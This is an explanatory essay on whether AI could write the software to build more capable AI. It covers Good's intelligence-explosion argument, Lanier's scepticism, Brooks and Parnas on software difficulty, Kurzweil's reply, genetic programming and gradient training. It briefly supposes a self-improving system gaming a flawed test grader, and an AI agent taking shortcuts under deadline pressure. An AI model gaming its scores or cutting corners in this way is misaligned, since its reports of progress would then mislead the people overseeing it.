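# Can AI write the software needed to build more capable AI?

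## What has to be written before an AI can build another AI

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system makes a better AI system, which in turn makes a better one. The idea is decades older than any machine that could attempt it. Before the process can start, somebody or something has to write the first system, and in 2000 the computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued that people had shown no sign of being able to do that. Most of what makes a modern AI system capable is in a form that nobody writes, so judging his argument requires some understanding of what "writing" an AI now involves.

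### Code and weights

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, consists of code and weights. Programmers write the code, which a person can read and edit line by line. The weights are a very long list of numbers that determine what the model does with the text it receives. A learning process sets these numbers. It starts with random values, has the model predict the next token (roughly a word or part of one) in some existing text, measures how wrong the prediction was, and adjusts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have improved it. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

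The code needed to build an AI can be very short. In February 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published microgpt, a single file that trains and runs a tiny language model. According to *microgpt demystifying llms*, the file has about 200 lines, which set the values of 4,192 weights. *Lessons From Microgpt* (2026) quotes Karpathy's note at the top of the file: "This file is the complete algorithm. Everything else is just efficiency."

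Apertus 1.5, an open model from a group of Swiss research institutions, is at the other end of the scale. Its larger version has 70 billion weights, and *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the file holding them is 132 gigabytes. Nobody can learn what the model will do by reading this file, let alone improve it by typing in better numbers. The model's developers write that they do not claim to understand its internal behaviour.

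Karpathy's "just efficiency" is true but a little misleading. Plain Python code like microgpt's would take far too long to train a model of that size, so much of the software is there to make training efficient.

### The software behind a model

Most developers who release a model's weights do not release the data or code. The Apertus team published both, and it lists fourteen code repositories.

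The work starts with data preparation programs, which collect text, images and sound, filter them, and convert them into tokens. Even collecting the data can cause problems. Many image collections are only lists of web addresses, so the Apertus team had to download the pictures from all over the internet. A few of the addresses were on security blacklists, and repeated requests to them led outside providers to block the supercomputing centre's shared internet address. This threatened the work of unrelated scientists using the same machine. The team stopped downloading and wrote a filter that checked every download against several lists of known threats. In its first full run, the filter rejected fewer than one download in 10,000.

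Training code then runs the cycle of guessing, measuring and nudging. For a large model, it has to divide the work among many chips, synchronise them, and save copies of the weights so that a crash does not destroy weeks of progress. It relies on kernels, low-level routines that specify exactly how a chip carries out one mathematical operation. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on another fully open model, attributes reaching 41 to 43% of the chips' theoretical maximum arithmetic rate to custom kernels and several other optimisations. In one stage of training, Apertus ran about 5% slower than comparable models, and Xu and colleagues trace most of the gap to the implementation of a single mathematical function.

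Somebody also has to manage the cluster, the hundreds of machines that run the job. Its software starts and restarts work, moves data and removes faulty machines. At one point, Apertus training on 256 machines slowed down roughly tenfold, but only when it resumed from a saved copy. Engineers eventually traced this to a cache limit deep in the network software. The longest stage of training for the large model took 463 hours, split into 65 stretches by failures and the schedule of a shared computer.

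After a model has learned from existing text, developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the learning process makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Somebody has to build these tasks. A programming exercise needs a problem, a way to score the answer, and a sandbox, which is a sealed-off computer where the model can run its code without damaging anything else. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), which describes the sandbox system of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, counts building these environments as a separate stage of training. In *InfiX-V1* (2026), training and evaluating one model took more than 100,000 sandboxes.

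Tests of ability are programs too, and they can be wrong. When the Apertus team ran a rival model, EuroVLM, through a test on diagrams, it scored 15.8%. It had mostly answered in sentences, and the marking program gave credit only for a bare letter. The same answers scored 64.3% with a more lenient marking program. An engineer who notices this can fix it, but a system that used such scores to guide its own improvement would have spent its effort learning to answer with single letters.

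The last piece is the scaffold, which some researchers call a harness. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, defines it as everything around the model that turns it into an agent: its instructions, tools and memory, the code that coordinates them, and the rules for when to stop. A model on its own takes in text and returns text. A coding agent is a model running in a loop with tools that let it open a file, change a line, run the program, read the error message and try again.

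Most of this software is ordinary engineering with familiar bugs, and very little of it looks like a theory of intelligence. It is hard because all of it has to work at once.

### How a compiler builds itself

Programmers have long used tools that help build their own successors. The standard example is the compiler, which translates code written by people into machine code that a processor can run. A compiler is a program, so its makers can write it in the language it translates.

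Building a tool with an earlier, weaker version of the same tool is called bootstrapping, and the first version always has to be made some other way. Suppose someone invents a programming language and writes its compiler in that language. The compiler must itself be translated before a machine can run it directly, but no other compiler for the language exists yet. The inventor might write a small, crude compiler in an older language, use it to translate the proper one, and then throw it away. In 1962, Tim Hart and Mike Levin at MIT used a different method. They wrote a Lisp compiler in Lisp and ran it on an existing interpreter, a program that executes code without translating it first, so that the compiler could translate its own text.

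A compiler can become faster by compiling itself, and the process can also reveal bugs. The standard procedure for GCC, a widely used free compiler, has three builds, which GCC's *Makefile Targets* describes. In the first, the compiler already on the computer translates GCC's source code. The resulting version follows GCC's rules for translation, but its own machine code is only as good as the old compiler could make it. In the second build, this new GCC translates the same source code again, and the second version may run faster because a better compiler produced it. In the third, the second version translates the source code once more. The third version should be identical to the second, because the first and second versions follow the same rules and so produce the same output from the same source code. If the second and third versions differ, there is a bug. GCC's installation notes recommend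 this procedure because it tests the compiler more completely and because the result "could also have better performance".

Recompiling can thus make a compiler faster once, but it does not improve the compiler's methods of translation. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, imagines an optimising program that gains perhaps 20% the first time it works on its own code, 3% the second time, and soon nothing. Those figures are illustrative, but GCC also stops improving when it is recompiled repeatedly. Some sceptics take compilers as evidence against runaway improvement in general, but the comparison is limited because an AI that programs might write better source code for itself, which a compiler cannot do.

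### Good's argument and its missing first step

The classic argument that machine improvement could run away comes from the statistician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned as follows:

1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
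3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and would leave human intelligence far behind.

Getting from the third step to the fourth takes a further argument, which the philosopher David Chalmers gives in *The Singularity* (2010). He starts from a machine that is better than people at designing machines. It can design something more intelligent than anything people can design. If people designed this machine, it is itself one of the things people can design, so it can design something more intelligent than itself. Its successor can do the same.

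The "if" matters because the inference relies on people having made the first machine. For a system whose weights came out of training, "designed" has to include "produced by a learning process that people set up". The argument also works only if each gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design the next machine, an assumption Yampolskiy points out in Chalmers's version.

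But the larger gap is at the start, because Good's first step only defines a machine more intelligent than any human and does not bring one into existence. Chalmers makes the existence of such a machine a separate premise, which he says "needs independent support". He thought the biggest obstacle to AI was software, not hardware, because no one had come close to finding the right algorithms.

Good wrote that people would need to understand more about the brain, or about thought, before they could design the first machine, which Good expected to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". Machines would design only the later ones. The guess about neural circuitry has held up well, since today's models are artificial neural networks.

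Good also required the machine to outdo people at everything, but his argument depends only on its skill at designing machines. The argument would work just as well for a system that was excellent at building AI but mediocre at poetry and law.

### What "self" refers to

Yampolskiy distinguishes three kinds of programs that change themselves. Some only alter their own code, as some computer viruses do to escape detection. Others get better at a task until the easy gains run out. A recursively self-improving system would also get better at improving itself. Buying more memory would not qualify, but inventing a faster kind of memory would. In 2015 Yampolskiy knew of no working system of this kind. Chen and colleagues distinguish bounded self-refinement, which improves a system against a fixed outside measure such as a set of tests, from open-ended recursive self-improvement, which also changes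 the measure or the mechanism of improvement. Nearly all the papers in their survey study the bounded kind.

After an AI has rewritten its code a few times, little of the original may be left, and it becomes unclear what the "self" in "self-improvement" refers to. Yampolskiy raised this question in 2015, and Salvaggio (2026) asks it of today's AI companies in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. For a modern system, the practical answer is to name the part that changes, which can be the scaffold, the weights or the training code.

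The scaffold is the easiest to change. It is ordinary text and code that an agent can edit without changing the model inside, and the edits take effect the next time the agent runs.

An agent cannot usefully edit weights by hand. It has to produce practice material or scores that a learning process uses to update them. *SIA* (2026) describes research on the scaffold and research on the weights as two separate camps, each of which holds fixed what the other changes, and tries to combine them. In its account, the second camp uses a hand-written pipeline to update the weights.

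That pipeline is training code. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) divides the field into changes to the model and changes to the scaffold, but training code deserves its own category. It is text, so an agent can edit it as easily as a scaffold, but the edit doesn't improve the model that made it. Only a new model trained with the edited code benefits, and training one takes a lot of computing. The main training of the two Apertus 1.5 models took roughly two million hours of chip time, even though both started from existing models. But a better learning process can improve every later model, which is much closer to what Good had in mind than a better set of instructions.

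### Systems whose behaviour nobody writes down

The term "complex adaptive system" comes up throughout the debate. It means a system of many interacting parts that change their behaviour with experience, so that the behaviour of the whole cannot be worked out by studying the parts separately. In an ant colony, for example, each ant responds to scent trails and to the ants it meets, and lays scent of its own. The colony finds short routes to food and abandons them when the food runs out, though no ant has a map. Internet traffic behaves similarly. A computer sending data slows down when some of it gets lost and speeds up when it gets through. Millions of these adjustments produce a pattern of congestion across the network that no programmer wrote.

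A person can write every rule for the parts of systems like these and still not know what the whole will do. This makes the question "can people write it?" ambiguous, since "it" could mean the rules by which a system learns or the abilities it ends up with. Writing the rules may be far easier than writing out the abilities, or the hard part may be finding rules that produce useful abilities.

Whether AI can write the software for better AI therefore depends on several questions that people often argue about as if they were one. Somebody or something has to write the first version, and Lanier doubted that people could. Once that version exists, it may be able to improve the process that made it, or it may stop improving after a round or two, as a compiler does when it compiles itself. Even if a system writes excellent code, progress may be limited more by a shortage of chips, by experiments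 that take months, or by not knowing which experiments to run.

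## The case that people cannot write the starting software

Good's argument depended on a first machine that nobody had built. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) thought this was reason enough to doubt the prediction. Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, was responding to friends and colleagues who expected computers to surpass people by about 2020, largely because processors kept getting faster. He agreed that processors were improving but objected that nobody knew how to write software that would make good use of them.

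He scatters the argument through a long attack on "cybernetic totalism", his name for the belief that people, culture and nature are all best understood as computation. Put in order, it runs:

1. If computers are to design their own successors, someone has to write the software that starts the process.
2. People have given no evidence that they can write such software.
3. Faster hardware will not provide it, because software does not get better just because computers get faster.
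4. Programs that evolve, through random variation and selection, will not provide it either. More than a decade of work on them had produced some impressive isolated results but nothing that made software in general better.
5. So there is no good reason to expect the process to start soon.

Lanier extrapolates from half a century of slow progress in software, so his argument weakens if progress improves. He allows that unforeseen intellectual achievements could change the outlook, and he does not claim to have proved that the process can never start.

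Lanier doubts evolved programs because of both their results and the way evolution works. Evolution makes small changes, so it gets stuck wherever every small change makes things worse, even if larger changes would lead to a much better design. Natural evolution has produced superb claws and fins, for example, but no animal has wheels. People invented the wheel, and Lanier suspects that human thought involves something that variation and selection do not explain.

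Lanier's main objection to AI optimism, which he calls practical, is that people who expect computers to write their own software soon will put up with bad software now. That may be true, but it has no bearing on whether anyone can write the starting software.

### Why software did not keep up with hardware

Moore's law, as Lanier states it, is that computing speed for a given cost doubles about every year and a half. Over thirty years, that is twenty doublings, or a factor of about a million. But in about 1990, Lanier's laptop took about an hour to index his files so that he could search their contents, and by 2000, when he had a far faster laptop with far more storage, he had to leave the indexing program running overnight.

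Part of Lanier's explanation is that the work often grows faster than the data. A program that compares every file with every other does about four times as much work when the number of files doubles. If the processor has also doubled in speed, the job still takes twice as long. Lanier writes that surprisingly few essential algorithms avoid this kind of growth. That is fair, but it sounds worse than it is. Sorting a million items, for example, takes only about twice as many steps per item as sorting a thousand.

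A better explanation of the slow indexing is that disk capacity had grown faster than read speed. Suppose a new disk holds a hundred times as much as the old one and the computer reads it ten times as fast. Reading every file once then takes ten times as long, no matter how fast the processor or how good the code is.

Unlike these two problems, brittleness makes a program hard to write. Lanier calls software brittle because a small fault can stop the whole program. In *Jaron's World*, a later magazine column, he contrasts this with living things. Flipping a single bit might crash a program, but a small change in DNA usually makes a small change in the animal, which is why gradual evolution can work. Programmers who change a piece of code to see what happens get such erratic results that they learn little. The same would be true of a machine that tried to improve its own code by trial and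 error.

The software engineer David Parnas had already given a more exact account in 1985, when he resigned from a panel advising the US government on "Star Wars", a planned defence against nuclear missiles, and submitted eight short essays on why nobody would be able to trust its software. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) explains that older kinds of engineering mostly deal with continuous behaviour. A slightly heavier load bends a beam slightly more, so an engineer who has tested a few loads can be confident about the ones in between. A program jumps between separate states, and its behaviour in one state may reveal nothing about its behaviour in the next.

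Large programs have too many states to test them all. A program with 100 independent yes-or-no conditions has 2^100 combinations, or about a million trillion trillion. At a billion tests a second, checking them all would take about 40 trillion years. Computer chips also have enormous numbers of states, but engineers build them largely from many copies of small circuits that they can test completely. Software has little repetition of this kind. Parnas thought this difference was fundamental and that better technology would not remove it.

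Size makes brittleness worse, partly because large programs contain a lot of old code. Lanier's *The Frontier Between Us* describes how layers of software become locked in place once newer layers refer to them. *Phenotropic Programming?*, Lewis's 2018 review of Lanier's ideas about software, discusses an example from Lanier's 2002 essay *The Complexity Ceiling*. One team simulates a heart and another simulates a lung. To connect their programs, the teams agree on a protocol, a fixed set of messages that the programs may send each other. Neither team can then change the protocol alone, and once others rely on it, changing it becomes too much work for anyone. The software therefore keeps whatever assumptions about hearts and lungs the teams held when they agreed on the protocol.

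Size matters so much because the number of possible conflicts between modules grows much faster than the number of modules. Among *n* modules there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 pairs for 10 modules and 4,950 for 100. Ten times as many modules therefore means 110 times as many pairs that might be incompatible. If each pair independently has a 1% chance of a subtle incompatibility, 10 modules have a 64% chance of fitting together perfectly. With 100 modules, there would be about 50 incompatibilities, and the chance of having none is practically zero.

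Good engineers avoid this by not letting every module connect to every other. If each module connects to only five others, 10 modules have 25 connections and 100 have 250, so the connections grow no faster than the program. Finding the right divisions is hard. Parnas spent years rebuilding a US Navy program this way. The project was meant to take two to four years and was still going in 1985. He concluded that the method reduces errors without eliminating them. He also concluded that engineers can usually find good divisions only if they have built a similar system before, which nobody had done for an AI that designs better AI.

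Lanier's last reason is that programmers are in a hurry. Writing code that is easy to change later takes time, and companies want a new version out for every new generation of processors. So programmers take shortcuts, and the software becomes more brittle. Lanier adds that many failings like this are systemic and "might arise even if non-human agents were writing the code". He does not develop the remark, but it is plausible, because an AI agent working to a deadline, with no responsibility for the next version, has as much reason to take shortcuts as a person does.

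### What better tools can remove

The classic argument against expecting too much from better programming tools is Frederick Brooks's *No Silver Bullet* (1986). Brooks, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina, divided the difficulty of software into two kinds. Essential complexity comes from the problem itself. A payroll program has to handle tax rules, overtime and people who change jobs halfway through a month, whatever language its author uses. Accidental complexity comes from the tools, such as an awkward programming language or a long wait to find out whether the program runs.

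A tool that removes only accidental complexity has a limited effect. If a fraction *a* of the total effort is accidental and the tool removes all of it, the work goes faster by a factor of 1/(1 − *a*). Removing half the effort doubles the speed, and a tenfold gain is possible only if at least nine tenths of the effort is accidental. Brooks doubted that so much was left to remove, because most observers already credited high-level languages, which spare programmers the details of the machine, with at least a fivefold gain in productivity. The formula is sound, but Brooks judged the accidental share of the remaining effort rather than measuring it.

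Brooks gave four reasons why the rest is hard. Software has to conform to laws, institutions and other programs, which different people designed at different times for no common reason. Users keep asking for changes. Programs have no natural shape that a designer could draw, as an architect draws a floor plan. Above all, somebody has to decide exactly what the program should do, and Brooks thought clients could not really know this until they had tried some versions of the program.

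Parnas had made a similar argument about "automatic programming", the hope that people would describe what they wanted and the computer would write the program. In the earliest paper he knew on the subject, from the 1940s, the "automatic" system punched holes in paper tape when programmers typed a short code. Before that, they had punched the holes by hand. Later the term meant translating languages like Fortran into machine code. Parnas concluded that it had always been a "euphemism" for programming in a higher-level language than the programmer then had. With each advance people had less detail to write, but they still had to work out what they wanted.

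Nobody could write a useful description of missile defence software for an automatic programmer, because the software would have to tell warheads from decoys whose characteristics would be unknown until the attack. Starting software for self-improving AI had the same problem. In 2000, people could state the goal of inventing a better AI, but nobody could have described what a program should do to achieve it.

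These arguments are weaker against AI than they look. Much of Parnas's case rested on the fact that nobody could test the missile defence system under realistic conditions or repair it during a war. He accepted that ordinary software becomes usable through trial and error, and AI developers can run a program, watch it fail and fix it as often as they like. The AI pioneer John McCarthy objected to the general claim in *Computing for SDI* (1985), writing that no law of computer science rules out verifying even the most complex programs.

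Brooks was writing about tools that help people express their designs. He did consider AI, but the AI of 1986 was mostly speech recognition, image recognition and expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists. He expected expert systems to do no more than pass on the habits of the best programmers to everyone else. His limit would not apply to an AI that could make good design decisions, because it would be working on the essential part.

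He predicted only that no single development would bring a tenfold improvement within a decade, and he expected steady effort on many fronts to bring one eventually. This supports Lanier's view that progress is slow, but it does not show that any particular program is beyond human ability.

### Human error or the nature of software

Lanier asks whether software is unwieldy only because of human error, or whether the difficulty is intrinsic to software. He writes that if predictions of superhuman machines have any credibility, no question matters more to the future of mankind. An AI that programs better than people could avoid the difficulty if human error is the only cause. But if the difficulty is intrinsic, the AI would face it too, and would probably find each larger and more complicated successor harder to build than the last.

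Lanier does not settle whether the difficulty of developing complex software is intrinsic, but he finds "some metaphorical support" for the view that it is. If species are like programs, nature has a software crisis too. Evolution is still slow after billions of years, even with improvements to the process such as the introduction of sex. Lanier suggests that finding workable new versions of a very complex system may take a long time, no matter who or what is searching.

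Lanier also argues that software and living things both build up layers, some of which change much faster than others. An operating system changes slowly, while the applications on top of it change quickly. Some of his colleagues thought a single fast layer would be enough. They imagined a neural network running on Linux that would grow with the hardware until it had a flash of insight and rewrote its own operating system. Lanier replied that in every known case, a layer that can change fast cannot change very much. Germs quickly become resistant to drugs but would take a very long time to evolve into owls. Programmers could quickly write a new Java applet, a small program that ran inside a web page, but it looked much like all the others.

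This argument is Lanier's only direct answer in the essay to the idea that a learning system might improve itself, and it rests on a handful of examples. Human culture looks like a counterexample. Lanier suggests that nature and nurture are slow and fast layers in the human mind, but human genes have changed little since the Stone Age, while what people know and can build has changed enormously. He says only that the trade-off "might be" inherent, which seems about as strong a claim as the evidence allows.

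By 2003 Lanier was instead blaming the basic tools and ideas of computing. *Why Gordian Software Has Convinced Me to Believe* (Lanier, 2003) traces brittleness to the founders of computer science, who modelled information on signals travelling down a wire. Such a signal means something only if both ends use the same protocol, and one mistake can make the whole message meaningless. Lanier thought the parts of a large program should instead recognise each other the way face-tracking software recognises a face, since pattern recognition tolerates the small errors it constantly makes.

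If that is right, software is hard because of a choice computer scientists made in the middle of the twentieth century and could still reverse. Brooks would have called the difficulty accidental. In the meantime, Lanier saw a bootstrapping problem, in which people could not write a program large enough to write the even larger programs they needed, for instance to simulate surgery. Error-correcting programs did not solve this, because a large one has errors of its own.

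His proposed solution remains largely untried. Lewis found a few experiments, such as a home energy system that can identify an oven by its electricity use, and some prototype programming tools, but no large program built on the principle.

Lanier's forecast about the size of programs has failed. *Interview with Jaron Lanier on "Phenotropic" Development*, a Slashdot post by Sky Lemon, quotes him as saying that programs would not get much beyond 10 million lines unless people found a new way of writing them. Another report, *Jaron Lanier tells coders to start from scratch*, gives the limit as 30 million. Programmers using conventional methods have since taken the Linux kernel past both figures.

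### What would happen if the software never came

Lanier imagined a future "planet of helpdesks". If hardware kept improving for another twenty or thirty years while software stayed mediocre, there would be so much computing that maintaining it would occupy almost everyone alive, which he thought might be good for employment.

In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007), a science fiction writer who helped popularise the idea of a technological singularity, describes a gloomier scenario called the "Age of Failed Dreams", in which people never work out how to "do the software". Projects meant to exploit more powerful computers fail in ever more spectacular ways, and customers stop buying better hardware because nobody can use it. Manufacturers then slow down, so Moore's law fails even though physics would allow further progress. The singularity still has not happened by 2040.

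Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, half-seriously suggested that the greatest possible effectiveness of software grows with the logarithm of the hardware's effectiveness. Each doubling of the hardware's effectiveness would then add the same amount to the software's maximum effectiveness, so a million times more computing power would bring about twenty such additions. No data support the formula, but it shows how hardware could improve exponentially while software improved only at a steady rate.

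Vinge still thought that the singularity was the most likely future, barring a catastrophe. He described the failure scenario so that people could watch for its symptoms, such as falling demand for better hardware. Demand for AI chips has instead surged in the 2020s.

### How much depends on who is programming

Lanier was describing the programmers of his day when he wrote that people had shown no sign of being able to write the starting software. This was fair in 2000, but it can go out of date. The pressure to release new versions every year or two also came from a particular market, though other programmers might face something similar.

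Some of his reasons apply to any programmer. Even a talented one can't reduce the number of comparisons in an algorithm that has to compare every item with every other, or the time it takes to read a full disk. However, these limits slow programs down and don't necessarily stop them from working.

Brittleness and old code are harder to classify. Conventional code is brittle whoever writes it, but a programmer that could keep a million lines in mind, or run ten thousand tests after every change, would get fewer surprises. Old code survives largely because people find it expensive to replace, so it would matter less if rewriting became cheap. Software would still have to conform to laws, customers and other people's programs, however good the programmer is.

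So software may be inherently hard but still much easier for some programmers than for others. The sceptics' own explanations often refer to human limits. Lewis quotes Lanier as saying in *The Complexity Ceiling* that human engineers' ability to analyse and manage software limits its complexity. Parnas blames surprises in well-organised programs on the human mind's inability to take in all the ways their parts can interact. Researchers can now use large programs written by AI agents to test how much of the difficulty came from human limits, which they could not do when Lanier asked the question.

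Lanier could be wrong about hardware and evolved programs and still be right to doubt the prediction. Even if faster computers had made word processors reliable, or evolved programs had become excellent at scheduling trains, that would not have shown that anyone could write a program that designs AI. Most software could also stay as bad as Lanier said and the process could still start, because it needs only one program that works well enough. The Apertus team ended up with a working model even though its training kept getting interrupted.

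The argument's weakest premise is that someone has to write the software. Lanier was right that nobody knew how to write out a brilliant engineer's abilities line by line, but a program that learns them might be very short, as microgpt suggests. People had already written learning programs by 2000, though none had learned nearly enough. Lanier rules out people, faster hardware and evolution as sources of the starting software, but his only argument against learning is that fast layers cannot change very much.

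## The case that the system can be grown instead of written

Lanier said little about learning, but his opponents relied on it. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who had worked on speech recognition and whose forecasts Lanier was attacking, replied in *One Half of an Argument* (Kurzweil, 2001). He denied that people would ever program human intelligence "link by link". He expected them to write a fairly modest program that organises itself, and complex behaviour to develop from it.

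Kurzweil's field, pattern recognition, already worked this way. Its engineers used neural networks, Markov models (which predict the next item in a sequence from its current state) and genetic algorithms (which select among random variations). These methods could produce behaviour their designers had not foreseen. Kurzweil warned that they were no "easy short cut" to intelligence, but thought they could make a system more complex without making it as brittle as hand-written logic.

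Kurzweil also defended ordinary software, less successfully. He pointed out that programs land aircraft and monitor patients in intensive care, and said he knew of no crash caused by automated landing software. These examples show that people can make complicated programs reliable when they understand the task, but nobody understood how to design a better AI. Kurzweil estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, while the processing power available for a given price doubled every year. Over thirty years, programmers' productivity would grow 32-fold and processing power a billionfold, which is the widening gap Lanier complained about.

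### The argument from the brain

Kurzweil's best evidence that a short program can produce a complex mind was the human genome. He estimated that, not counting repetition, it holds about 23 million bytes of useful information, less than Microsoft Word did. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, more than four million for each of those bytes, so the genome cannot list them. It sets up processes that begin with a lot of randomness, and the connections organise themselves as a person experiences the world.

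This is a strong argument that such a program can exist. But it doesn't show what the program should contain, and evolution took billions of years to produce the one in the genome.

Kurzweil proposed to find out by studying the brain, region by region, and copying its methods. The researcher Lloyd Watts had already built software models of more than a dozen regions involved in hearing. A speech recognition system that used these models as its first stage could pick out one speaker against background noise, which Kurzweil said no earlier system could do. He thought thirty years was a conservative estimate for modeling all the brain's several hundred regions in detail, and he expected software to match human intelligence by around 2030.

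Kurzweil's date has held up much better than his method. Nobody has detailed models of all those brain regions yet, though his thirty years run until 2031. Language models arrived without them, and their designers borrowed little from the brain beyond the general idea of a network of simple connected units. Kurzweil stressed that the brain "is not one big neural net", because each region has a different design. A language model comes close to being one big neural net. In *microgpt*, Karpathy describes a large one as mostly the same two-part layer repeated, sometimes more than a hundred times.

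### Growing programs by selection

Alan Turing suggested in 1948 that a computer could search for intelligent programs by something like evolution. The best-known later version is genetic programming, which John Koza of Stanford University championed. Koza (2010), in *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming*, describes a process with four steps:

1. The computer generates a population of random programs.
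2. It runs each program and scores the result.
3. It makes a new generation, mostly from the high scorers, by copying some, changing some at random and combining parts of others.
4. It repeats the scoring and breeding until a program is good enough.

In one run, the goal was a low-pass filter, a circuit that lets low frequencies through and blocks high ones. Each program in the population was a set of instructions for building a circuit, starting from something as simple as a single wire. The best circuit in the random first generation had one useful component, a capacitor that weakened high frequencies a little. By the end, the best was a ladder of seven rungs, each with a capacitor and an inductor. It was close enough to George Campbell's 1917 design to infringe his patent.

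Evolution started with one component because the parts of a working circuit all have to be in suitable places and have values that suit one another, and a random circuit becomes extremely unlikely to meet these conditions as the number of components grows. Lanier would have recognised this problem. Selection gets around it only if a small part of the solution is already useful. One capacitor filters a signal slightly, but the first tenth of a payroll program can't pay anyone. This probably explains why genetic programming did so well at circuits, lenses and antennas and so badly at ordinary software.

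Koza counted 76 results by 2010 that were "human-competitive", meaning they met at least one of eight standards, such as matching a patented invention or doing well in a contest against people or programs written by people. Nearly thirty of them date from 2000 or earlier. They include many circuits, a few quantum algorithms, a procedure for sorting seven items in 16 steps, and a football-playing program that ranked in the middle against 34 programs written by people. Practical use was still rare. MIT Technology Review's *Origin of the Patents* (2001) mentions only "a few high-end engineering design applications".

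Over the next decade, genetic programming produced an antenna for a NASA mission and two inventions new enough to patent, both for controllers, which hold something like a temperature or a speed at a set value. It also produced designs that did the same jobs as twelve patented circuits and lens systems. Only two infringed the patents. The other ten either fell outside the patents' wording or solved the problem in a completely different way, so the method did more than rediscover what engineers already knew.

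A more radical experiment dropped the engineer's goal. The biologist Thomas Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* describes Tierra, an artificial world he created in which small programs copied themselves, mutated, and competed for processor time and memory. The first program had 80 instructions. Parasites soon evolved. According to *Evolving Parallel Computation*, they ran their neighbours' code instead of carrying all of their own. The shortest independent program had 22 instructions, and the University of Delaware Messenger reported that it reproduced almost six times as fast as the first program.

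That is an impressive optimisation, but it improved a skill the ancestor already had. Tierra had its own bootstrapping problem, since it started from what Ray (1995), in *Tierra*, calls "hand crafted organisms already capable of replication". It also didn't reward programs for doing anything useful to people.

Lanier was right in 2000 that evolved programs had done nothing to improve software in general, and mostly right for the next ten years. The clearest exception in Koza's list is from 2009, when Stephanie Forrest and three colleagues used genetic programming to repair bugs automatically, though in programs that people had written. Systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve have since improved on blind variation by having a language model propose the changes.

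None of this refutes Kurzweil, who agreed with Lanier that a huge genetic algorithm would get stuck before it reached human intelligence.

Koza's record is harder to reconcile with Lanier's claim that software does not get better just because computers get faster. Between 1987 and 1994, Koza's group solved only toy problems on its machine and produced no human-competitive results. Between 2000 and 2002, the group produced twelve on a machine 13,900 times as fast, and runs of about a month on that machine led to the two patentable inventions. The group's methods also improved over those years, so faster hardware does not explain all of the improvement. Still, unlike a word processor, a program that searches for solutions can use extra speed to try more of them.

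### Growing weights by correcting errors

Training a neural network changes its weights but not its program. Karpathy's microgpt is a small example. It learns from about 32,000 first names to predict each letter from the ones before it. Its 27 possible outputs are the 26 letters and a marker for where a name starts or ends.

The program measures each error as −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct symbol. If the model was certain and right, the error is 0. If it gave all 27 symbols the same probability, the error is −ln(1/27), or about 3.3. An untrained model starts near this level because its weights are random.

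The program then calculates the gradient, which measures how quickly the error changes as each weight increases. For example, if the error is *ab* + *a*, weights of *a* = 2 and *b* = 3 give an error of 8. Increasing *a* by a tiny amount raises the error by four times that amount, and increasing *b* raises it by twice that amount. The program therefore reduces each weight in proportion to its effect. If it subtracts 0.01 times each effect, *a* becomes 1.96, *b* becomes 2.98, and the error falls to about 7.8. Karpathy's program refines this rule by also taking recent gradients into account.

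After 1,000 such steps, microgpt's error is about 2.37, which means its predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among 11 equally likely symbols instead of 27. It can also invent names, such as "kamon", "karai" and "vialan", though nobody gave it a rule about what names look like.

Training with the gradient has a huge advantage over genetic programming, which has to try a change to find out whether it helps. Testing the weights one at a time in a model with 124 million weights would take at least 124 million runs for a single step. Backpropagation, the standard method, works backwards from the error to find the effect of changing each weight, all at once, with about as much computation as a few runs.

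Training works only because a small change in a weight normally makes a small change in the output. In this respect, weights are like Parnas's loaded beam, which bends slightly more under a slightly heavier load, and unlike conventional code, where a small change can have a large effect. Kurzweil was therefore right that a system could become more complex without becoming more brittle in Lanier's sense.

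Lanier also worried about getting stuck where no small change helps. In principle this can happen in training, but in practice it has mattered much less than he expected. A large network has so many weights that some combination of small changes nearly always seems to reduce the error.

### How much code makes how many weights

Karpathy's *nanoGPT*, a program from the end of 2022, has about 300 lines that define the network and about 300 that train it. It can reproduce the smallest version of GPT-2, the language model that OpenAI released in 2019, in about four days on eight data-centre chips. This version has 124 million weights, or about 207,000 for each line of code.

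nanoGPT doesn't reproduce GPT-2 exactly, because OpenAI never released GPT-2's training text and Karpathy had to use an imitation of it. On that text, nanoGPT's model reaches an error of about 2.85, against 3.11 for the original. The original also reaches about 2.85 after some extra training on the same text, so the two models are about equally good.

The 600 lines are an undercount, because nanoGPT relies on PyTorch, a large library that calculates the gradients, and on several other libraries. Karpathy has also written llm.c, which trains the same size of model in about 4,000 lines of the lower-level languages C and CUDA (Willison, 2024, *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*). His later nanochat has around 8,000 lines, which cover everything from preparing the text to a web page for chatting with the model (Willison, 2025, *nanochat*). One version of the model has 1.9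 billion weights and cost about $800 to train, according to the same source.

| Program | Lines of code | Weights | Weights per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| microgpt | 200 | 4,192 | 21 |
| nanoGPT | 600 | 124 million | 207,000 |
| llm.c | 4,000 | 124 million | 31,000 |
| nanochat | 8,000 | 1.9 billion | 240,000 |

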